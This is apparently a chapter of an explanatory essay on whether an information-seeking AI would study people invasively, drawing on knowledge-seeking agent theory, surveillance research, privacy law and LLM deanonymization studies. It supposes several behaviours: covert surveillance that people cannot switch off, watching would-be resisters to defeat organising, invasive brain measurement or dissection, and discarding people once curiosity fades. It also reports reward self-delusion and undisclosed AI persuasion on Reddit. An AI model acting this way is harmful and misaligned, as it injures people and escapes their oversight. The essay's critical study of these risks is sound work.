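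Now suppose ticket records raise the chance to 90%. A passenger survey would either lower it to 80% or raise it to 95%. The survey would yield about 0.04 bits of information, but the AI would send the bus whatever the result, so the survey has no value to the AI. A perfect forecast would still save 10 points on average, and the AI should get one only if doing so would lose it fewer than 10 points.

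Several observations can have value together even if each has none alone, as Krause and Guestrin explain in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014). If the AI repeated the survey and each result were independent evidence, four unfavourable results in a row would lower the chance to about 26%, and a fifth would lower it to about 14%, at which point the AI would keep the bus in the depot. So an AI can't conclude that it knows enough just because no single measurement would change its plans.

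In practice, a little information can be enough. Krause and Guestrin tested their methods on sensors that helped control a building's lighting. One reading per sensor each day was almost as useful as ten. They estimated that the sensor network could last three times as long without a significant loss of comfort or energy savings. An AI running a bus service might similarly need very little information about Ana.

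They also note that a medical test can carry risks for the patient, and that testing should stop when its drawbacks outweigh the value of anything it could reveal. A doctor counts harm to the patient among those drawbacks, but an AI would do so only if its goals gave it a reason to.

### One channel runs dry

A worked example with invented numbers shows why an AI might move from records to a more invasive channel. Suppose it wants to know how afraid Ana is of driving. People's fear varies along a bell curve with a variance of 1. Ana plays down her fear in everything she writes, as many people do, and some people distort their fear more than others. Each record therefore reflects

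true fear + personal distortion + passing noise

The distortion has a variance of 0.25 across people but is the same in all of one person's records. The noise has a variance of 1 and differs in every record.

Reading more records averages out the noise but not the distortion. After k records, the variance that remains in the AI's estimate is

1 / (1 + 1/(0.25 + 1/k))

As k grows, this approaches 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. For a bell curve, the information gained is half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the variance has shrunk, so endless records yield

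½ log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 1.16 bits

Now suppose the AI could also measure fear directly in Ana's brain, with an error variance of 0.01 that has nothing to do with how she writes. The remaining variance would fall from 0.2 to 1/(5 + 100), or about 0.0095, for a further gain of

½ log₂(0.2/0.0095) ≈ 2.20 bits

| Records read | Variance remaining | Bits gained from the records | Bits a direct measurement would add |
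|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 2.38 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1.14 | 2.22 |
| Endless | 0.20 | 1.16 | 2.20 |

After 100 records, all the messages Ana could ever write would add only another 0.02 bits. The records have reduced what the direct measurement could add by about a third, and more records will not reduce it much further. An AI that has learned nearly all it can from records can therefore still have a strong incentive to measure people directly.

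Whether the AI acts on that incentive depends on what it counts against the measurement. If each bit is worth 100 points to the AI, the measurement's 2.20 bits are worth 220 points. The AI would go ahead if it counted only the surgeon's time, at 50 points, but not if it also counted the harm to Ana, at 1,000 points. If it only had to decide whether to offer her a bus pass, the records might already be enough, and the 2.20 bits would then have no value to it.

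The example assumes a brain measurement far more accurate than current scanners can provide. In the study by Marek and colleagues, the best prediction from brain scans correlated with the trait at 0.39. Once the AI had learned all it could from the records, a scan of that quality would add only about 0.03 bits. An AI that understood this would have little reason to scan Ana today, though it might have a reason to develop better scanners.

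It could also look for other gentle sources of information. Ana's sister and her old driving instructor would also be biased, but in different ways from Ana. If each source were as biased as Ana's records and the biases were independent, 25 of them together would be as informative as the direct measurement. It would be hard to find 25 sources with independent biases, though, because many people who know Ana will have heard about her fear from her.

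A direct measurement would have biases of its own, so repeating it would eventually stop helping too. The AI could then build a better instrument. If each new instrument had a tenth of the error variance of the last, each would add about 1.7 bits for as long as there was finer detail to measure. So an AI that values bits for their own sake would gain less and less from each channel, but its gains need not shrink as it moves to more precise ones.

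### Agents that want only to learn

Computer scientists have studied what an AI would do if its only goal were knowledge. Laurent Orseau proposed the first of these knowledge-seeking agents in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). It needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world completely. Such an agent is a mathematical ideal that starts with a set of hypotheses, each specifying how the world would respond to any sequence of actions, and updates their probabilities as it acts and observes.

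*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. An entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it can't predict, while an information-seeking agent looks for observations that will change its beliefs about which hypothesis is true.

Entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents can behave differently when something is truly random. Suppose a badly tuned television shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns of static every second. Each pattern is worth ten bits to an entropy-seeking agent, because it can't predict which will come next. Opening a door to find out which of two equally likely rooms is behind it would be worth only one bit, so the agent would watch the television forever. An information-seeking agent that already knew the static was random would learn nothing from it and would open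 the door.

*AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) tested this in simulation. The agents moved around a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, with a source of random noise next to their starting point. The entropy-seeking agents stayed by the noise and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored the maze normally.

The information-seeking agent comes from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), which shows that the agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. Such an agent performs an experiment only to learn from the result, so it has no reason to perform one whose result it can already predict. The paper does not discuss experiments on people, but by the same logic the agent might have a reason to dissect someone until it could predict what it would find, and would have none after that.

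They also showed that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would presumably have little left to learn. We might similarly expect it to put off destroying anything irreplaceable. If it killed Ana to map her brain, it could no longer ask her questions, so it would want to finish its other experiments on her first, and those might also be invasive.

An entropy-seeking agent, by contrast, might keep asking Ana the same survey question every day, because much of the variation in her answers may be random, or it might just as well ignore her and watch the television.

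But an agent can't always tell whether something is random. If all its hypotheses are deterministic, leaving nothing to chance, then anything it can't predict is something it doesn't yet know. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the two kinds of agent are then the same. So an information-seeking AI that believed every change in Ana's mood had a discoverable cause would keep looking for the causes, while one that attributed the changes to chance would not.

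### What counts as knowing everything

In another of Aslanides's experiments, agents explored a maze with one dispenser, a square that gave a reward 75% of the time. The information-seeking agent's objective didn't include the reward, but finding the dispenser provided information about the maze. Aslanides gave the agent one of two sets of hypotheses and ran it for 200 steps.

In one set, the only unknown was which square held the dispenser. Once the agent found it, no uncertainty remained, so every action was equally worthless to the agent and it moved at random. By the end, it had visited 77% of the maze on average, but this figure varied widely depending on how soon it found the dispenser.

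In the other set, any square could hold a dispenser, independently of the others. Finding one therefore gave the agent no information about the rest, so it kept exploring and visited 99% of the maze on average.

The maze and the agent's goal were the same both times, and only the hypotheses differed. An AI whose hypotheses about Ana concerned only how often she took the bus could likewise have nothing left to learn about her after reading her travel log. An AI with the same curiosity but a separate hypothesis for the size of each of her synapses would still have almost everything left to learn. So "an AI that wants to know everything about people" is an incomplete description of a goal, because it doesn't specify which differences between people the AI has hypotheses about.

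With a broad enough set of hypotheses, complete knowledge may be impossible. Aslanides's example is the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Looking at emeralds today can't rule that out, just as ten years of bus trips can't rule out a strange reaction from Ana to something new. An AI could give such hypotheses very low probabilities, so that it would gain little by testing them, but it would never be completely certain.

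### An agent that doesn't cheat

An AI that wanted to minimize its uncertainty might be able to do so by making the world simpler, without learning anything. Whether a knowledge-seeking agent would do this depends on exactly what it wants.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compare agents that can use a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. They argue that an agent designed to maximize reward would use the box to give itself the maximum reward, and that one designed to predict its observations would use it to make them predictable. They also argue that a knowledge-seeking agent would have no lasting use for the box, because it would learn nothing from observations it had made up. They support most of these claims with informal arguments rather than full proofs.

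For similar reasons, a knowledge-seeking agent would have less to gain by stealing Ana's car to settle whether she will drive to work. Its hypotheses already cover what she would do with and without the car. Stealing it would reveal only how she copes without a car, and couldn't change which hypothesis about her behaviour with one is true.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable kind for a general AI in the real world, because the other kinds they consider would lose interest in the world and care only about maintaining their false observations. The knowledge-seeking agent is "interested in every part of its environment", which keeps it from deceiving itself. That interest also gives it a reason to study people, since they are part of its environment, and nothing in its goal protects them.

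### Curiosity that fades

Most AI systems pursue a goal other than information and explore only to pursue that goal better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent of this sort called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq usually takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. Sometimes it goes on an "expedition", a series of actions it chooses purely for the information they will yield.

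For each length of m steps, Inq finds the expedition with the highest expected information gain. The probability that it follows this expedition at any given step is the smaller of

1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × expected gain

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. The first of these limits keeps long expeditions rare. It is 1/2 for an expedition of one step and 1/1,100 for one of ten steps. The other makes exploration less likely as Inq has less to learn.

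Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of exploring eventually falls to zero. If Inq's initial uncertainty is finite, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so the expected gain from every expedition must eventually shrink. They also proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means its expected reward approaches the best any agent could achieve from the same position. The proof assumes that a computer could calculate the probabilities that govern the world, and that Inq does not become more and more farsighted.

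An agent can keep exploring even as its probability of exploring falls toward zero. Cohen and colleagues mention an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t, so the chance is 0.1% at step 1,000. On average, it explores about 14 times in the first million steps and less than once in the next million. It will still explore infinitely often if it runs forever.

Inq also ignores harm when it explores. If a brain scan would yield 2 bits of information and a questionnaire 0.1, Inq rates the scan as the better expedition, even if the person objects. Cohen and colleagues tested Inq only in simple mazes, so this application to people is an inference from the formula. But it shows that fading curiosity limits how much an AI explores but doesn't make its exploration less harmful. The most invasive experiments might come early, when the AI has the most to learn.

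### The theorem about the cat

The same researchers later proved that if an agent explores enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*).

An event becomes inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognizable chances to cause it. More exactly, there is no longer any recurring kind of situation in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

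The theorem assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, that the real world is one of these, and that the agent runs forever. It also assumes that the agent never approaches a state where it can expect nearly the maximum reward from then on. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption, but add that the result holds without it for all known strongly asymptotically optimal agents.

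To see why the theorem is true, suppose the agent has pressed a button a hundred times, never got anything good from it, and decided never to press it again. In one possible world, everything so far has looked exactly as it has in the real one, but the 101st press brings maximum reward forever. The agent would do badly in that world. Because it has to do well eventually in every computable world, it can't give up on the button. The same argument applies after any number of presses, so the agent tries everything again and again.

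If each attempt has at least a probability ε of causing some event, the chance that the event still hasn't happened after n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1%, that is about 0.004% after 1,000 attempts, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

Cohen and colleagues were mainly interested in the possibility that the agent destroys itself. An agent that tries everything will eventually try something fatal, unless it has lost the ability to try it, which is why their paper's title mentions incapacity. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

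The theorem covers any event that can be defined by what the agent does and observes. Although it isn't about experiments on people, we can infer from it that dissecting someone would also either happen or become inaccessible to such an agent. It might become inaccessible because people had made it impossible, because the agent had been destroyed or because there was nobody left to dissect.

This inference is weaker than it sounds. The theorem applies equally to the event that the agent gives away everything it owns, so it doesn't show that the agent prefers invasive study. It also sets no time limit, so an event that takes a trillion years to happen would satisfy it. No real AI could meet its conditions exactly, because no computable agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable world, as Cohen and colleagues had noted in their paper on Inq.

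An agent that weighs the benefits of exploring against the downsides can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. One always gives half a point. The other has a 50% chance of never giving anything; otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown time and one point from then on. At the start, trying the second action once is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a point falls to 1 in 103. The agent would then expect to lose more than it gained from another attempt, so it never tries again, accepting the risk that it might be missing out on a large reward.

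For most AI systems this seems the more realistic model. Under it, an AI could decide that an invasive experiment wasn't worth doing even though it would have learned something. But the agent in the example stops because of what it loses by exploring. If an AI lost nothing it cared about by running invasive experiments, then by the same logic it would have no reason to stop while they still had some value. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor, which is one of several possible remedies.

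### After curiosity is satisfied

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued since the early 1990s that a curious AI should get its reward from learning progress. One measure of progress is how much better the AI becomes at compressing its observations, which means describing them in fewer bits.

Suppose Ana took the bus on half the days of a year and drove on the other half. An AI that has found no pattern in her trips needs 365 bits to store them. If it already has the weather records and finds that she tends to drive when it rains, it needs only about 171. The 194 bits saved are its reward for the discovery. Storing the same log again would bring no further reward, because the AI has already learned the pattern.

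An AI that wanted learning progress would also gain nothing from watching television static, because static has no pattern to discover. Aslanides describes Schmidhuber's idea as closely related to the entropy-seeking agent, but an entropy-seeking agent would watch the static forever. On Schmidhuber's view, an AI that wants learning progress loses interest both in what it can't learn and in what it has already understood.

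While an AI is still learning about people, its curiosity gives it a reason to study them, perhaps invasively, and to keep them available for study. Once it has learned all it can, curiosity no longer gives it a reason to cut Ana open or to keep her alive. If it wanted the land she lived on for a power station, curiosity would not stop it from taking the land. Alexander imagined a similar case, in which an AI lost interest in people and took the Earth apart.

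Musk might reply that people will keep doing new things. The limit on total information gain applies to what the AI was uncertain about at the start, so if its hypotheses don't cover people who haven't been born yet, each new generation might give it more to learn. But an AI that understood people in general might treat the details of their lives as noise. An entropy-seeking AI would still seek out that unpredictability, but it could get more of it from random noise on a television screen.

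The AI might also doubt that it had learned everything, and keep some people in case a new question came up. But a few thousand might be enough to answer questions about people in general.

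## Could constant surveillance take the place of invasive study?

An AI could collect data all day from Ana's phone, her car and the cameras on her street instead of scanning or dissecting her brain. This would leave her body intact but intrude on her private life, so without her agreement it would still be a form of invasive study. At best, surveillance could replace the worse forms, which enter the body or manipulate people.

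Surveillance helps most with predicting what one person will do. It can also show how people behave on average, though a bus planner can usually learn that from ticket sales. Surveillance would have recorded some of what was missing from the Fragile Families children's records. For example, a camera in Lola's home would have shown the neighbour who got her ready for school.

Constant surveillance is less useful for finding out how people would respond to something untried. It would capture more accidental experiments, such as a week when a fault let everyone ride free, and more of the facts needed to compare similar cases. But the record would still be observational. *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults*, which used two weeks of data from people's phones, notes that its design could identify associations but not establish causes. Surveillance is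 least useful for learning the mechanism inside a person, just as filming the box with the lamp for a year would not show how many internal states it had.

### Phones and registers

Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, tried to predict people's scores on a 300-item personality questionnaire from their phone activity. Volunteers in Germany installed an app that logged their calls, app use, music and movements for 30 days, but not what they said or wrote. The 624 people in the final analysis produced about 25 million logged events, or some 1,350 per person per day.

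The typical correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.37 for extraversion and 0.40 for sociableness, which is one part of extraversion. Calls at night were among the best predictors. Prediction failed for agreeableness, where the correlation was only 0.05. Using the same conversion as for brain scans, a correlation of 0.40 is about 0.13 bits, roughly what the best scans revealed about crystallized intelligence. Earlier studies using only social media activity had reached an average correlation of 0.34, so a month of constant logging was not clearly better.

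Stachl and colleagues expect that microphones, cameras, longer logs and the content of messages would improve their predictions. But they were predicting people's answers to a questionnaire, which are easiest to get by giving people the questionnaire.

Some governments keep a different kind of continuous record. Denmark's registers track the jobs, incomes, addresses and medical visits of about six million people, day by day. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) wrote out each person's entries from 2008 to 2015 as a sequence, rather like sentences, and trained a model called life2vec on the sequences. The model predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. This was about 11% better than the older methods the researchers tried.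 It also predicted answers to four personality questions better than guessing, but it clearly beat a simpler neural network on only two.

LifeSentence, the language model that Liu and colleagues trained on about 65,000 German life histories, shows how much researchers can gain from using existing records better. It correctly predicted the kind of event that came next in someone's life 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. The histories came from a survey that people had agreed to answer, so these gains required no surveillance.

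### Watches and sleep laboratories

A watch can record some things people don't know about themselves. Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, used recordings from 122,640 people in Britain, China and the United States to build and test a model called Sensori. The model could use one day of wrist movement to distinguish men from women almost perfectly (AUC 0.995).

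The researchers then tested whether adding wrist movement data improved a model that identified diseases from a person's age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity, smoking and drinking. It did for 52 of 102 conditions, where it typically raised the AUC by 0.06. For 26 of 87 conditions, it also improved predictions of who would develop the disease later. The largest gains were for neurological and psychiatric disorders, so a wrist sensor can provide some information about the brain.

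A night in a sleep laboratory provides more information, partly because it includes electrodes on the scalp. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SleepFM on 585,000 hours of recordings of brain activity, heartbeat, muscles and breathing. From one night's recording, it predicted who would die within six years with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for a model that used age, sex, body mass index and ethnicity. For mental disorders, SleepFM's average AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.66 for the other model. Most of the recordings came from patients whose doctors suspected a sleep disorder or another illness, so the model might be less accurate for the general public.

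Sensors add less where good records already exist. *Beyond the Clinic* (2025) reports that adding wearable data to health records consistently improved predictions. For heart failure, though, predictions from the records alone had an AUC of 0.86, and the wearable data raised it by only about 0.02.

### Does accuracy level off?

That depends on what the additional surveillance records. The most favorable evidence comes from Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*. They trained models at Google on data from the watches and fitness trackers of up to five million people, and tested the models on 35 tasks, such as detecting insulin resistance and depression.

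| What increased | Study | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| People in the Dutch registers | Sivak and colleagues | Little gain beyond about 100,000 people |
| Entries in a person's Danish records | Savcisens and colleagues | No clear effect overall, but more health entries helped |
| Days of wrist movement, from one to six | Wang and colleagues | Generally the largest gain from the second day, then smaller ones |
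| People recorded and size of model together | Narayanswamy and colleagues | Similar gains from each tenfold increase, with no levelling off |
| Kinds of data, adding registers to a survey | Sivak and colleagues | F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 |

In the Dutch contest to predict births, adding more people to the same kind of records soon stopped helping. The best register model scored an F1 of 0.50 when trained on about as many people as the survey had, and 0.59 when trained on about four million. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, and more records of the same kind would probably not have helped identify them.

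Longer recordings of one person have diminishing returns because people repeat themselves. Sensori's summaries of two days from the same person were very similar, even when one was a weekday and the other a weekend day. *SensorPersona* (2026) describes a system that uses phone sensors to write descriptions of people. Users rated these descriptions 4.35 on average, and ratings from those with more than 100 hours of data averaged 4.53, so longer recording may have helped a little.

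The Google result doesn't imply unlimited progress either. If each tenfold increase in people adds about the same gain, going from five million people to everyone alive would add only about three more such gains. Narayanswamy and colleagues also caution that a model of a population is not a forecast for an individual.

Adding a new kind of data is often more useful than recording the same kind for longer. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on behavioural measures from 162,000 people's Apple devices, such as step counts and walking speed. Combining it with a model of raw pulse signals improved results on most of 57 health tasks. An AI trying to improve its predictions would therefore have more reason to add new sensors, and its surveillance might keep spreading into new parts of people's lives. But Apple's participants gave informed consent and chose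 which data to share, so recording on this scale doesn't have to be invasive.

### Who is collecting new recordings

AI developers already pay for recordings of things that people rarely write down. In April 2026, Meta told employees that it would log their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the company said its models were good at coding but still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

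Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. In June Meta let them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that they could also ask for an exemption. Meta suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that employees across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Meta said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

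Robot developers want video of people working with their hands. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a startup that pays gig workers to film what they do from their own point of view. The company says three leading AI labs are among its customers. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (NPR, 2026) describes a textile factory worker in southern India who earns $90 a month and was wearing a camera for the third time as she packed aprons. She learned from the reporter that the video was meant to train robots to do her job.

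Companies are also developing devices that could listen all day. Horsey (2026), in *What Meta's AI Pendant Always-on Audio Means for Your Daily Privacy*, reports that Meta plans to start testing a pendant with always-on audio recording in 2027. Mirchandani (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware product sounds more like a companion than a speaker*, reports that OpenAI is working on a screenless speaker with advanced sensors. The devices' advertised purpose is to assist their owners, and a device that can record all day doesn't necessarily supply training data.

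These projects show that companies find existing records insufficient for some purposes. They don't show what an AI would want, because people chose those purposes. Meta wanted software that could use a dropdown menu, and once it had that software, more recordings of dropdown menus would have had little value. Nobody involved was trying to learn everything about the people recorded, but an AI with that goal could take over microphones and cameras that companies had already installed.

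### How people behave when someone is watching

People often change their behaviour when they know someone is watching, an effect psychologists call reactivity. Srigley and colleagues (2014) measured it in a hospital where electronic counters recorded how often staff used the hand-sanitizer dispensers. Staff used them about three times as often when a hygiene inspector was in sight.

Suppose Ana normally takes the bus on half of all days, but takes it on 80% of days when she knows that an AI is recording her. A long recording would make the AI very sure of the 80%. It would then do worse at predicting her unwatched days than someone who knew nothing about her. We can measure this by the average surprise, in bits, at what she does:

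knows nothing about her, and predicts 50%: −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit per day

trusts the recording, and predicts 80%: −½ log₂ 0.8 − ½ log₂ 0.2 ≈ 1.32 bits per day

More recording can't correct this, because watching her openly is itself an intervention. An AI that wanted to know how she behaves when left alone would therefore have a reason to watch her in secret.

Letting people control the recording, however, can leave gaps in the data. Meta's employees could pause the tracking during sensitive tasks, so the data would have been missing those tasks. Stachl and colleagues reminded volunteers to turn location tracking back on if they had switched it off. An AI that cared only about complete data would prefer that nobody could switch the recording off.

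Surveillance may also discourage people from reading or saying things that are perfectly legal, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In June 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to reveal how extensively the US government was monitoring the internet. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell afterward by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method of analysis. To an AI studying people's interests, they would seem to have become less curious about terrorism.

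The evidence for chilling effects has limits. Page views can't show who stopped reading or why, and interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. People might expect reading about terrorism to get them into trouble, but they may be much less careful about which bus they take. People also get used to being recorded. Stachl's volunteers knew about the app on their phones, and their behaviour still revealed something about their personalities, although nobody knows how much more a secret app would have revealed.

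An AI could also deal with reactivity without spying. It could compare Ana's behaviour under observation with records from before the observation began. Or she could agree to let it record her on 30 days of the year without telling her which days, and she might stop thinking about it after a few weeks. Secrecy carries a risk for the AI too, because people who discovered it might behave as if they were always being watched.

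### What the law allows

European law restricts secret monitoring but doesn't rule it out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data. The organisation must normally tell people what it collects and why, and may collect only what it needs for that purpose. A plan to record everything about Ana in case it proved informative would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. The rules are stricter for health data and looser for scientific research.

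In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind every EU country, ruled against Romania partly because Romanian courts had not established whether an employer had warned an engineer before reading his messages. But in *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court accepted ten days of hidden filming in a supermarket because the manager had good reason to suspect staff of serious theft; general curiosity about them would presumably not have been enough.

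Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act bans using AI to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a short list of purposes, such as finding a missing person.

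Enforcement is harder. Stachl and colleagues complained in 2020 that, despite the GDPR, the trade in data that had left people's phones was largely beyond the authorities' control. Stricter control is possible. Researchers analysed the Dutch registers inside a secure computer system and could not take out data about individuals. The contest organizers also left out prescriptions, treatments and healthcare costs because they were too sensitive.

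Few laws deal specifically with neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the brain or nerves. The EU has no separate law for it, but the GDPR applies if the data can be linked to a person. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025. UNESCO's member states adopted nonbinding recommendations on neurotechnology in November 2025.

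California's definition of neural data excludes information that a company infers from other kinds of data. A recording of Ana's brain waves during sleep would count, but a guess about her state of mind based on her phone calls would not, even if it were more accurate. Other privacy rules may cover the guess, but laws that protect only brain measurements give companies a reason to learn about people's minds by watching them instead.

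### A substitute or a first step?

Surveillance could make more invasive methods unnecessary for an AI whose main goal was to predict people. It might learn from a heart-rate sensor that Ana is more afraid of driving than she admits in her messages. In the earlier example, a direct brain measurement could add 2.20 bits of information, but only 1.80 if the AI also had a sensor that was as biased as her messages in a different way. If the AI also gave some weight to the harm surgery would do to her, a few such sensors might be enough for it to decide against surgery.

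A completeness-seeking AI would still want the remaining 1.80 bits, and surveillance could help it get them. The recordings would show whose behaviour it could not predict, and it could examine those people next. Like Ana's messages, they could also help it interpret her brain scans.

There is little direct evidence that surveillance leads to worse methods. Companies and governments have watched people on a vast scale for years without going on to dissect them. But they have had other reasons not to, such as laws, public opinion and a lack of interest in the results, and some of these might not restrain an AI.

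Surveillance also gives the observer power, whatever its original purpose. Sensors that record Ana's commute also show where she is, when she is alone and whom she talks to. An AI that held back from harming people only because they might resist would have less reason to hold back if it could see every attempt to organise. Meta's employees were able to petition against the tracking because they knew about it, but people whom an AI watched in secret would not know to object. Even if they found out, the AI could read their petition before anyone signed it.

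## Does learning from records harm anyone?

An AI can learn about a person from her old posts without scanning, following or experimenting on her. But it could use the posts to work out things she never chose to tell anyone, and someone could use what it learned to manipulate her. She might object to anyone modelling her at all. Some philosophers also worry that a detailed enough model of her might be able to suffer.

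### Working out what people did not say

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone complaining on a forum about always getting stuck at a junction waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

The researchers collected 520 profiles from Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms. They read the comments and recorded whatever they could work out about eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels the researchers were fairly sure of, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. Its first guesses matched most often for sex (97.8%) and least often for income (62.5%).

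These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who could have been wrong about the users. They cover only details the readers could infer, so they don't mean that GPT-4 could discover 85% of what people keep private. But the readers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web. GPT-4 had only the comments, and using it cost about a hundredth as much. When a commercial tool removed places, names, dates and ages from the text, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%.

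Several harmless facts can together identify someone. Picking out one person from 8 billion takes log₂(8 × 10⁹), or about 33 bits of information. Melbourne has roughly 5 million people, so learning that a writer lives there gives about 10.6 bits. The writer's sex adds one bit and the year of birth about six, which leaves about 30,000 people. An unusual job and a hobby might then be enough to identify the writer.

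### Naming an anonymous author

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether AI agents with web access could identify people from anonymized online profiles (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026). They removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The agents correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. Most pseudonymous users would be harder to identify, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide.

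The figures were lower for interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. Lermen and colleagues tested agents on 33 of the scientists interviewed and judged that the agents had identified nine. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews, most with people in other jobs, and verified 43 matches (3.4%). They also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, and the best agents identified 47% to 48% of these people. Someone with little public presence is evidently much safer from identification than someone with a website.

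The newest models can sometimes identify a text's author without a web search. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time and asked who wrote it. It named the reviewer in 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public. It also named the user behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. That figure was 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year and 2% for people with none.

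A model therefore identifies a reviewer mostly from the reviewer's other writing. Someone who wrote a frank review in 2020, trusting the conference to keep it anonymous, couldn't have known that a model would later recognize the style and ideas. Wrong answers could also do harm, since the 25 people whom the agents wrongly named on Hacker News might have had to answer for comments that somebody else wrote.

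If an AI worked out that Ana wrote an anonymous post about her fear of driving, and did nothing with it, her life would go on as before. Many people would still say that the AI had wronged her, as a stranger would by secretly reading her diary. But it could harm her more by telling her employer or using her fear to influence her.

### From a profile to an experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich used details they had inferred about people to try to influence them. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The researchers told nobody that an AI was writing the comments.

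The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. For personalized replies, one language model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments, and other models used these guesses to write an argument. Generic replies used only the post itself. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

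| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalized AI replies | 18.0% |
| Generic AI replies | 16.8% |
| AI replies in the forum's own style | 9.0% |
| Ordinary human comments | 2.7% |

The comparison with humans is rough, because the AI's replies were the best of 16 drafts and the human comments included hasty ones. The details the Zurich team inferred about people made little difference, and with only 478 posts in the analysis, a gap of 1.2 points could easily be chance. In much larger experiments with 76,977 people, Hackenburg and Tappin also found that personalization increased an AI's persuasiveness less than training and prompting did.

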